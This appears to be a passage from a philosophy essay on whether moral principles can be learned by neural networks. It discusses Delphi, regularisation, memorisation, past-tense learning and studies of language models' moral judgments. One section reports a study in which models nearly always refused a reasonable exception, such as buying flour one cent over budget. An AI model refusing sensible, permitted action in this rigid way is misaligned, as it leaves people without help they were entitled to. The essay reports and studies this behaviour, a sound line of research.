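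The game can't settle which of them is right about morality. It has only twenty kinds of characters, and the network received 42 facts about each dilemma, so nothing unforeseen could turn out to matter. The models also predicted what players chose, not what they should have chosen. Because players disagreed, no model could predict every choice correctly. If 78% of them save the woman, the best possible prediction for that dilemma is wrong 22% of the time.

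### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released in 2021, judged almost any situation described in a sentence or two. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, started from a language model, a network that had already learned to process text. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, collected from large numbers of people, and gave it no general ethical principles. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples from the collection that it had not seen in training, it gave the expected judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time.

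These results look like what Dancy hoped for, since Delphi had learned from particular situations and its verdicts changed with the details. But Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) argued in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* that if Delphi could generalise to new situations, it must have learned some general principles. To find out which, they adapted questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. They gave Delphi several versions of each statement because its answers depended on the wording.

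Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi gave more importance to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally, and with none that allowed harming some people for the greater good. They noted that these are roughly the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who had probably supplied many of the judgments Delphi was trained on.

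But Delphi didn't apply these apparent principles consistently. It approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it would kill one worker instead of five, although this harms one person for the greater good. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, and of sacrificing someone in eight other dilemmas. It rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows the traditions of society and the claim that such an action may be wrong. It also classified as wrong eleven of sixteen acts that were merely odd, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad.

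Fraser and colleagues rely on much the same idea as the argument that nobody could learn to judge new cases unless right acts shared a pattern. Their questionnaires show that Delphi had general tendencies, but the streetcar verdict suggests that it could agree with a general statement without judging cases by it. Delphi's mistakes don't support particularism either, because a wise person's judgment wouldn't depend on how someone worded the question. A particularist would want the verdict to change when the facts change and otherwise stay the same.

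Developers now give much broader systems a capacity for moral judgment. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, describes how they train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. Some developers also have the model criticise its answers against a written list of principles, so the training again includes rules.

Other researchers selected 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi's public demonstration and had the language model GPT-4 list values, rights and duties that bear on each. In 2024 they used the resulting 218,000 items to train a system called Kaleido. As Queloz explains, Kaleido suggests a hundred considerations for each situation, removes the irrelevant ones, and labels the rest as supporting the act, opposing it, or doing either depending on context. The last label leaves room for reasons that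 change polarity, though the labels reflect what GPT-4 tended to write and not necessarily what matters.

### Are trained weights a code?

A trained network is finite, and a computer can apply it mechanically. This may seem to refute the claim that nobody can codify practical wisdom. A very small network shows what is right about this. Let f be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, and let g be 1 if the listener is grieving and 0 otherwise:

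verdict = f − 2 × max(0, f + g − 1)

The part that begins with "max" is a hidden unit, which stays at 0 unless the remark is funny and the listener is grieving. The network gives a funny remark 1 at the party and −1 beside the mourner, and it gives a remark that isn't funny 0 in either conversation. The polarity of funniness changes, but the network still follows a principle, because it is the earlier rule about jokes written another way.

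Larger networks are harder to translate into words, so whether they count as codes depends on what "uncodifiable" means. Suppose it means that no finite set of rules gives the right verdict in every case, or that nobody could get the right verdicts by applying rules mechanically. Then a network that never made a moral mistake would show that practical wisdom is codifiable, because a patient clerk could do the network's multiplication by hand without any moral judgment. Nobody has built such a network, and the existence of imperfect ones proves nothing. McDowell expected every code to give some verdicts that struck the people who wrote it as wrong, and Delphi's verdict on the salad is a good example.

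The claim might instead be that no code in purely non-moral terms would work. Guarini's network may not meet this standard, because someone had to decide that Jill's case involved an "imposed burden" or that the victims were "innocent" before the network could classify the case, and those decisions may take moral judgment. A network that received only non-moral descriptions and always gave the right verdict would be a code even in this sense. It would also pick out the right acts without using moral terms, which people who believe in shapelessness think is impossible. They could reply that the acts might still have nothing in common except the network's verdict, much as a list of every possible case doesn't show what the cases share.

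Finally, if the claim is that wise people can't state what they know as rules that others could learn and use, neural networks don't count against it. Delphi has about 11 billion weights, and reading them would not teach anyone when a promise is binding. The weights also aren't a moral principle in the demanding sense, because saying that the network gives an act a high number doesn't explain why the act is right.

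McDowell already accepted that a scientist might use the state of a person's brain to predict what that person will write next in a series. He could also accept that a machine might predict a wise person's verdicts, and still deny that the machine's formula was what she understood. Networks therefore support Dancy's claim that moral judgment needn't begin with a supply of principles, but they don't show that there are no principles to find. That depends on whether someone can summarise what a network has learned in terms that explain its verdicts. We can do this easily for the joke network, Guarini did it roughly for a network with 24 hidden units, and Fraser and colleagues had only partial success with Delphi.

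### Is moral truth harder to learn than factual truth?

Queloz argues that morality is an especially hard subject for language models. He begins with a hope expressed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that models can overcome gaps and errors in their training data because "all the true things are connected in the world". Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent and support one another. Suppose a grid of nine squares has a single x, in the middle of the left-hand column. If you forget that the x isn't in the right-hand column, you can work it out from the facts that it isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. Similarly, a language model could in principle fill in a missing fact about geography, or reject a false claim that doesn't fit the other facts.

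Queloz doubts that moral truths support one another in this way. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles the conflicts. Suppose you believe that honesty favours telling a friend the truth and that kindness favours saying nothing. Both beliefs can be true, unlike two conflicting beliefs about geography, and whichever course you choose, you may have reason to regret what you gave up. If pluralism is right, a model can't infer missing moral truths from the ones it has learned as easily as it can infer missing facts. Queloz adds that developers who filter out inconsistent moral claims may distort what they want the model to learn. Even Kaleido, which represents conflicts explicitly, can only be as comprehensive as its data.

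The part of the argument about consistency is weaker than it looks. Honesty can count in favour of an act while kindness counts against it. These are contributory claims, and both can be true without contradiction. They would contradict each other only if they were claims that, all things considered, you ought to tell your friend the truth and ought not to. Some pluralists believe in such dilemmas, but most everyday conflicts of values are not of this kind.

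The stronger part is about whether moral truths support one another, and here pluralism may not be enough. Ross was a pluralist who thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it. If he was right, a model that had learned this from a few cases could infer how promises count in all the others, and only the weighing would remain hard. If holism is true, the model can't safely infer even whether a reason counts for or against an action. But if Cullity is right that promises and pleasures lose their force in orderly ways, a model could learn a good deal about new cases from old ones.

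The difference isn't simply between morality and facts, either. Knowing a million telephone numbers won't help you work out a missing one, and Queloz allows that other subjects may lack system too. In morality, one judgment often supports another. If it would be wrong to break a promise to your sister for a football match, it would probably be wrong to break it for a concert. Delphi's 92.8% suggests that people's everyday moral judgments have a lot of this regularity. It doesn't refute Queloz, because the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, and he claims only that moral truths are harder to learn, not impossible. Researchers could test this claim directly by removing comparable numbers of moral and factual statements from a model's training data and seeing which it recovered better.

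If moral truths support one another so little, people should have the same difficulty, since they also learn from a limited number of examples. Queloz could reply that people don't have to infer everything, because they can judge for themselves what matters most in a situation. He argues that nobody else can make this judgment for them. Even if a model listed every relevant consideration and recommended an act, the person who asked would still have to decide whether to do it. The same is true of advice from a wise friend, though, and Queloz accepts that it would be true even if all values fitted together perfectly. His argument gives us a reason not to hand over our decisions to a model, but it doesn't show that a model would judge badly.

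His argument is most convincing about unusual cases. A model trained on ordinary promises may generalize correctly to another ordinary promise, but not to the exception that a promise to a robber isn't binding. If it can't infer such exceptions, its training examples have to include them, and training has to preserve them alongside the much more common cases of binding promises.

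## Does learning from examples preserve exceptions?

Most people who hear a joke aren't in mourning, so someone who learns about jokes from everyday examples will meet many funny remarks that were worth making and very few reversal cases, in which a consideration counts in the opposite direction from usual. A good learner picks up both the usual pattern and the reversal, while a worse one picks up only the usual pattern and treats the cases with mourners as noise. A small model helps show when each happens.

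### One rule and one exception

Suppose that the true value of making a remark is F − 2FG, as in the tiny joke network, where F is 1 for a funny remark, G is 1 for a grieving listener, and both are otherwise 0. The simplest model to fit to examples of this rule is an additive one, a + bF + cG, which gives each fact a single fixed weight. If all four combinations of F and G are equally common, the additive model with the smallest average squared error is 0.5 − G:

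| Remark | Listener | True value | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not funny | Not grieving | 0 | 0.5 |
| Funny | Not grieving | 1 | 0.5 |
| Not funny | Grieving | 0 | −0.5 |
| Funny | Grieving | −1 | −0.5 |

This model gives funniness no weight. Being funny adds 1 to the value of a remark when the listener isn't grieving and subtracts 1 when the listener is, so the two effects cancel out. If instead only 1% of listeners were grieving, for funny and unfunny remarks alike, the weight would be 0.98. But an additive model has to use the same weight whether or not the listener is grieving, so it can't represent the reversal, whatever examples it learns from.

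The remedy is to count "a funny remark to a grieving listener" as a further feature, much as atomists build background conditions into a whole reason. Suppose the learner already knows that funniness usually counts in favour of a remark, and has to find out only how much grief changes this. Its formula is F − wFG, and the right value of w is 2. Designers often add a penalty for large weights, a technique called regularisation, to stop a learner from adjusting its formula to every accident in its examples. If p is the share of all cases that are jokes to grieving listeners, and λ is the strength of the penalty, the learner looks for the w that minimises

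p(2 − w)² + λw²

The first term is the average squared error, because the formula is out by 2 − w in these cases and exactly right in all the others. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so −2p(2 − w) + 2λw = 0, which gives

w = 2p / (p + λ)

The predicted value of a joke to a grieving listener is 1 − w, or (λ − p) / (λ + p). This should be negative, but it is negative only if p is greater than λ.

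Suppose that 1% of cases are jokes told to grieving people. If λ is 0.001, w is about 1.82 and the predicted value is about −0.82, so the learner keeps the exception in a slightly weakened form. If λ is 0.02, w is about 0.67 and the predicted value is about +0.33. This is lower than the value for jokes told to other people, but it is still positive, so the prediction still favors telling the joke.

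An overall score would hardly reveal the mistake. If one joke in a hundred has a grieving listener, a judge who ignores grief is right about 99% of jokes but wrong about every reversal case. Delphi could likewise have scored 92.8% on everyday judgments whether it had learned many rare exceptions or hardly any. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that current tests obscure how language models do on rare material. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that the scores of different kinds of language model varied much more on rare words than on common ones, so a test of common words would hide much of the difference between them.

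The joke model makes the learner's task too easy in some ways. The learner already knows which combination of facts matters, and every example has the correct label. The network that learned from the Moral Machine game received 42 facts about each dilemma, which form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three. Larger groups matter because some exceptions, such as the mourner who wants to hear funny stories about his father, involve at least three facts. In another way the model makes the task too hard, because it contains only one exception, whereas a real learner might find that illness and heartbreak change the effect of a joke much as grief does.

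Large networks don't have one weight for each exception either, and their designers don't always use an explicit penalty. But ending training early has an effect similar to a penalty's. Suppose w starts at 0 and each training step changes it by 0.1 times the slope of the average error. If 10% of cases are jokes told to grieving people, the prediction for those jokes turns negative after 35 steps. If only 1% are, it takes 347 steps. So a learner with no penalty can still miss a rare exception if its training is too short.

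### Simple patterns come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of this bias in experiments where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the right answer perfectly. The networks relied only on the simple feature. When the researchers scrambled the complex features, the networks still classified everything correctly, but they did no better than guessing when the simple feature was scrambled.

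A network has learned a shortcut if it relies on a simple feature that stops predicting the answer outside the training examples. For example, the rule "if it's funny, say it" would work well at parties but could fail elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace many of the problems of modern networks to shortcuts, and suggest that animals and people may take them too.

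Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also learn simple patterns first. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a body of text that preserved relations among words only up to a chosen group size, such as two or three. They compared performance on these copies and found that transformers first learn relations among a few words, and keep learning relations among larger groups after they stop improving on the smaller ones. The exception about grief depends on a combination of two facts, so we might expect a network to learn it after the rule about funny remarks.

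Simplicity itself may not explain these results. *Position* (2026), a paper about how to study AI training, points out that networks may just favour patterns that occur unusually often in training data, and that simple patterns may be common because of nature or the way we collect data. Moral examples don't help to separate the two explanations, because the rule about funny remarks is both simpler and much more common than its exception. In the joke model, either cause is enough to lose the exception, because a penalty discourages the extra complexity and a short training run gives the model too little time to learn a rare pattern.

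Mistakes in how the examples describe each case make exceptions even harder to learn. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict labels from strings of 0s and 1s in which some digits had been randomly flipped. The labels were always correct for the original strings. The transformers did well with some functions, such as whether most of five chosen digits were 1s. With many randomly chosen functions, they did nearly as well as possible on new strings with flipped digits, but failed on strings without any. Peters and colleagues think this happened because the function that best predicts labels from faulty strings is often simpler than the true one, and transformers tend to learn simple functions anyway.

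Something similar could happen with jokes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 listeners are grieving, and the record of whether a listener is grieving is wrong 5% of the time. The records will list 95 mourners and 495 other people as grieving. About 84% of the people listed as grieving are therefore not grieving, so the best guess is that a joke to any of them is worth telling. A learner that ignores grief does as well as anyone could with these records, but it will still be wrong about later mourners who are described correctly.

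### Why it can pay to memorise

A learner can also simplify too much. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers examples unlike any of the others, such as the only picture of a particular species in a collection of bird photographs. The picture may be a one-off or mislabelled, in which case the learner loses nothing by ignoring it. But it may represent a rare kind that will come up again, and the learner can't tell which from one example. Because rare kinds together make up a large part of many collections, Feldman concludes that the learner has to memorise even the useless examples to come close to the best possible accuracy.

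He measures memorisation of an example by comparing training runs with and without it. If a network classifies the example correctly in 90% of the runs that include it and in 20% of the runs that don't, the example's memorisation score is 0.7. The network gets the example right mainly because it was trained on that example, not because the other examples support the answer.

In one of Feldman's calculations, a learner sees 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them will make errors about 7 percentage points more often than the best possible learner, which is wrong about 15% of the time. Feldman concludes that penalties, and anything else that limits memorisation, can reduce accuracy,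 and can reduce it more for rare groups. This happens to the jokers' mourners when λ is 0.02.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training 2,000 networks on different random selections of 70% of the data. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing these images reduced accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but some of the memorised images were mislabelled and presumably contributed little. For 1,462 test images, about 3% of the total, the networks' success depended heavily on particular memorised images, and for 1,298 of these it depended on just one.

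This somewhat supports the particularist's view that a single case can teach us something that no general pattern in the other cases would. A generalist can reply that each memorised exception is one more clause in a long principle. Both have to explain how the learner recognises a new case of the same kind. Feldman's result assumes that what a learner memorises about one case carries over to others of its kind. Memorising that a promise made at knifepoint isn't binding will help a network with a promise made under blackmail only if it already represents the two as similar. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that a network can combine rare things it has memorised to handle new cases.

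A single judgment that some promise wasn't binding may record a real exception or one person's careless answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorisation may make a network worse when many of its labels are wrong. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) studied language models that solve problems in steps. In familiar problems, correct steps relied more on memorised material than incorrect ones did. In rarer problems this relation changed, and memorised material could mislead a model into continuing as if it were solving the common version. Similarly, a learner that remembers many ordinary moral cases may still mishandle an exception, although remembering one exception helps with others like it.

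### "Goed" and "went"

Children learning English have to learn a rule for the past tense and many exceptions to it. Marcus (1996) explains in *Why do children say "breaked"?* that most verbs take "-ed", but about 180 don't. Parents almost never say "breaked", so children who say it aren't simply imitating them.

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) describes three stages in how children learn the past tense. At first they use a few common verbs and usually get them right, including irregular ones such as "went". Then they learn many regular verbs and begin to apply the -ed rule to new ones. If an adult persuades them that "rick" is a verb, they say "ricked". They also start to say "goed", and later "wented", where they used to say "went". Finally they recover the irregular forms and keep the rule for new verbs. The stages overlap, and the same child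 may say the right and the wrong form in one conversation.

Rumelhart and McClelland built a network to reproduce this history. It received the sounds of a verb's root, such as "go", and learned from examples to produce the sounds of the past tense. They gave it no rule about "-ed", and it used the same weights for regular and irregular verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the result to a honeycomb, which gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing on one another, though the pattern isn't stated anywhere in the wax. According to *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, the network's errors during training broadly followed the children's, coming after a period of correct forms. But when tested on 86 verbs it hadn't seen, the network gave a wrong or ambiguous form for 37.

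Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised the network in 1988. *Are we there yet?* (2019) summarises their alternative, on which people form regular past tenses with an explicit rule and remember the irregular ones. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992) uses a version of this view to explain why children say "goed". Remembering "went" blocks the rule, but a child who can't retrieve "went" in time applies the rule instead. The study examined 11,521 irregular past tenses from 83 children and found that the median rate of wrongly adding "-ed" was only 2.5%. The more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their children made this mistake with it. But the mistakes didn't become more common as children heard or used a larger proportion of regular verbs, which counts against explaining them as a single network's response to changes in its examples.

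*More overregularizations after all* (2000) replied that a low overall error rate can conceal long periods of frequent mistakes, and found such periods in three children. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Kirov and Cotterell trained more modern neural networks on English verbs and argued that the results answer many of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and thought it wasn't clear who had won.

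The two accounts resemble positions in the dispute about moral principles. Pinker and Prince's speaker has a general rule and a list of exceptions, as some generalists think a wise person has, whereas we don't need to attribute a rule to Rumelhart and McClelland's speaker. On either account, a speaker can learn both the regular pattern and its exceptions. Language models can also learn both. Most English verbs that take an object have a passive, but people don't say that an hour "was lasted" by a meeting. *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023) found that a model trained on roughly as much language as a person encounters matched people's judgments about such verbs.

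However, irregular verbs are easier to preserve than most moral exceptions. "Went" is one of the most common words in English, and it is the same word each time, so a child only has to remember it. Promises to robbers are rare, and no two mourners are in exactly the same situation. But a mourner's feelings explain why a joke would hurt him, while nothing about going explains why we say "went". A learner that picked up the explanation about the mourner could apply it to listeners it had never met.

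Too many exceptions can also prevent someone from learning the rule. The linguist Charles Yang proposes that learners adopt a rule covering N kinds of item only if it has at most N / ln N exceptions. For 16 sentences, the limit is 5.77. In one experiment, 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule when 5 of 16 sentences broke it, but not when 6 did. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested the idea on small language models and found no significant drop in learning at Yang's limit. The models often learned a rule well with more exceptions than he allows, which suggests that a network can absorb many exceptions and still learn the pattern.

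### When do exceptions survive?

In the joke model, the learner keeps an exception if it is common enough to outweigh the penalty. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, found that frequency has a similar effect on GPT-2, an early language model. He trained it on an invented language in which every string ended in A or B. The probability of each ending depended on the word before it, which was X or Y, and on the word before that. After one pass through the examples, GPT-2 had learned the difference between X and Y but treated all strings with X alike. By the twentieth pass, it also distinguished among strings with X. When a combination was rare, GPT-2's predictions stayed closer to the average for the whole group.

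Statisticians call this partial pooling, and the joke model does it too. Its prediction for a joke to a mourner is a weighted average of the usual value, +1 (weight λ), and the exceptional value, −1 (weight p). Kapatsinski also found less pooling when the members of a group varied more in their behavior. This suggests that an exception may be easier to keep if the learner has met other exceptions to the same rule.

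More training reduced the pooling, but a learner that keeps every apparent exception will also keep some that are only accidents of its examples. GPT-2's predictions matched the true probabilities best after eleven passes, then got worse because the model fit such accidents too closely.

A larger collection of examples can help even if exceptions remain equally rare within it. Suppose the penalty is added to the total error rather than the average error. With 1,000 cases, including 10 jokes to the grieving, and a penalty of strength 20, a learner predicts +0.33 for these jokes, as before. With 10,000 cases, including 100 such jokes, and the same penalty, it predicts −0.67. Repeating examples may also help. Friedman and colleagues' models learned their rule from fewer sentences when they saw each one ten times instead of four. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which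 transformers given the same amount of training did better on mathematical tasks with a smaller set of repeated examples than with a larger set used once.

Designers can also include more exceptions in the training examples. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes briefly training a small model to find which examples remain difficult, then repeating or rewording them in the main model's data. In the joke model, raising the share of jokes to the grieving from 1% to 5% changes the prediction from +0.33 to −0.43 when λ is 0.02. But if some descriptions don't mention the listener's state, the learner will then overestimate the chance that the listener is grieving. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that balancing the data isn't always enough, because networks can still do worse on a group whose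 examples are more complex for the network.

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence about choosing examples. The study compared language models with 303 people. In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake but not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% would buy it, whereas the models nearly always refused. Across all the scenarios, the refusal rates of one model, GPT-4o, differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Further training on people's yes-or-no answers reduced the gap to 29.3 points, and training on just 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 15.9. On scenarios not used in training, the gap for the models trained with explanations was 23.6 points. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved about as much without explanations.

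These models were given the rule, so their mistake was applying it too strictly, not failing to learn an exception from rare examples. Agreement with 303 Americans also isn't the same as good judgment. But the improvement on new scenarios suggests that examples of exceptions to one rule can teach a model something about when to make exceptions to others.

A learner needs this ability because designers can add only the exceptions they have thought of. If no example contains a joke told to a grieving listener, p is 0, and with any penalty w is 0 too. The learner will then value a joke told to a mourner the same as one told at a party, unless it has learned from other cases that grief is relevant.

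## Do today's language models tell relevant context from irrelevant context?

Researchers test whether a language model recognises what matters in a moral case by changing something about the case and checking whether the model's verdict also changes. The interpretation of the result depends on whether the change should have mattered.

Suppose we tell a model that Clara has promised to bring a stallholder £100 tomorrow, and ask whether she ought to do it. We can then vary the story:

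| Version | What is different | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| He held a knife to her throat until she promised. | A relevant fact | Yes |
| She gave him her word that he would have £100 from her the next day. | Only the wording | No |
| He was holding a knife when she promised, because he was filleting a fish. | A detail that only looks relevant | No |

A model that always tells Clara to keep her promise is following a crude rule, but it will be consistent, and right about every version in the table except the first. A model that releases her whenever the story mentions a knife is sensitive to context, but it will wrongly release her from her promise to the fishmonger. So a good test has to include changes that matter as well as changes that don't. It also has to ask for reasons, because a model can reach the right verdict by luck, as it would if it excused Clara from paying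 the robber on the grounds that £100 is a lot of money.

Such a test can't show whether a model has implicitly grasped principles, because it measures only how reliably the model judges, and particularists and generalists both want a good judge to be reliable.

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid survey respondents. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar think that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so we should hold models to the same standards as each other. A model's verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat morally similar situations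 alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable ones.

These criteria are sensible, but someone still has to decide which situations are morally similar. That is easy in the case of the fishmonger's knife and harder for many of the changes researchers have tried.

### Telling the same story differently

Delphi's answers depended on how people worded their questions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how far this is true of later models, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One language model rewrote the posts, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided whether to blame the writer, the other party, everyone or no one. Their developers have since replaced all four of these models.

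When the researchers gave a model each unchanged post three times, its verdicts differed for 8.3% of posts on average. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, so they had no detectable effect beyond this inconsistency. But retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that every one kept the original's central conflict. The retellings also dropped the forum's jargon, so point of view may not explain the whole effect.

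How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered about as much. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers usually tell a model how to behave, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the post and weren't asked to assign blame, they blamed solely the writer in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% under the standard instructions. That comparison is rougher because another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

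No particularist would call this sensitivity to context, since moving the instructions changes nothing about the quarrel. Other changes are harder to judge. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her very anxious. At first three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. This may be an overreaction to one sentence, but a friend hearing the story might also think less of a man so sure of himself. The researchers accept that such remarks can add evidence as well as rhetoric.

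Most of the instability was in close cases. When the researchers altered the posts, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, but verdicts against the other party changed only 8.9% of the time. A thoughtful person might also waver over the tea, but we can't say how much, because the study didn't show the rewritten posts to people.

Training can make a model's moral verdicts steadier without making them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to argue about moral questions by rewarding its own arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of difficult dilemmas before this training and 6.6% after. But when the model was given both sides' accounts of a conflict, it sided with whoever was telling the story 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% after. It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's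 framing of a problem.

### When doing nothing decides the outcome

Another way to reframe a case is to change what will happen if you do nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying badly injured in the road. A friend with you knows how to kill it humanely. In one version he will do it only if you ask, and in the other he will do it unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have him do it?" and "Will you stop him?" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias. Two "yes" answers show action bias, while a "yes" and a "no" together mean the model favours the same outcome in both versions.

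They tested eight models on 218 such pairs. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download. Gemini also answered "yes" twice in 22.7% of pairs, which makes its low rate less impressive. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same developer. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6.0% and 25.2%. Several of the thirteen models are now old. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues had chosen pairs on which a language model gave conflicting answers when imitating five kinds of moral philosopher. The original eight models averaged about 17% on a random selection of pairs, compared with 30% on the chosen ones.

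No people took this test, but Lee and colleagues report that Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), using 13 pairs, found stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

A particularist may object that two "no" answers aren't necessarily a mistake. Many people think killing is morally different from letting die, as some of Thomson's critics do about the violinist. Someone might also refuse to order the deer's death and yet be unwilling to overrule a friend who knows more about animals. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that either acting or not acting is better. But this defence doesn't work for every pair. They also describe a model that would let an operation go ahead if it was already in the diary but wouldn't arrange the same operation for the same patient. It is hard to see how an entry in the diary could be a reason for either answer.

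Lee and colleagues also tried several ways of asking the eight models to think before answering. The averages were:

| Instruction | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
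| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Generalists can take some encouragement from the last row. The average understates the benefit because stating a principle made one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer "no" twice in almost 90% of pairs. Among the other seven models, the share of consistent pairs rose from 66% to 76%, slightly more than with step-by-step thinking. But a bad principle can also make a model consistent. For example, a model that applied the principle that nobody should ever take part in killing an animal would answer consistently about the deer, and those answers would leave the deer to die slowly.

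### Do verdicts change when they should?

Tests like these reward a model for keeping the same judgment. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, instead looked for changed judgments. They gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which someone could do some good by breaking a moral rule, along with versions that strengthened the case for breaking it. Some versions spelled out the benefits. Others described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced a stranger with a family member. For example, a law-abiding person who wouldn't smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for her own child.

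Each model answered each version 60 times, with the question worded in three ways and the options in both orders, so that effects of wording and order would average out. Sauter and Schirmer then measured

shift = probability of breaking the rule in the new version − probability of breaking it in the original

If a model would smuggle the medicine for a stranger in 20% of its answers and for a child in 30%, the shift is 0.10. Most shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15, and nearly all models moved towards breaking the rule. A model's shift didn't depend on how strictly it had followed the rules in the original dilemmas.

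Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Family ties shifted people's verdicts most, by an average of 0.122, followed by vivid suffering (0.105) and the explicit benefits (0.083). For most of the models, the benefits had the largest effect. Agreement with people about the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of agreement about what should change. GPT-4o mini matched people's verdicts on 65% of the originals, and an older model, OpenHermes 2.5, on only 35%. But when the suffering was vivid, OpenHermes's shifts across the dilemmas correlated more closely with people's (0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o mini). These figures are uncertain because there were only 20 dilemmas, and both models are out of date, but the results illustrate why a high score on a fixed set of cases may be weak evidence of how a model will handle the next variation.

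Not all these shifts clearly count in the models' favour. If the patient is your child, that is a new fact, and most people think it gives you a new reason. "Terrified screams" may add nothing that the original story didn't already imply. Someone who decides to help only after hearing about the screams may have finally understood how bad things are, or may have overreacted to the description. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they had no irrelevant changes for comparison. Without them, the study can't distinguish a model that recognises good reasons from one that responds to any emphatic addition.

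A further experiment shows that sensitivity to context can fall far short of wisdom. Sauter and Schirmer compared Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity on the original dilemmas with its activity on the altered ones, and extracted the typical difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity as it ran made it more responsive to family ties, for instance, and subtracting it made the model less responsive. A developer could therefore increase a model's concern for family in every dilemma at once. But good judgment requires giving family different weight in different situations. A football coach's son should matter a great deal to him when the boy needs a lift home and not at all when the coach is picking the team.

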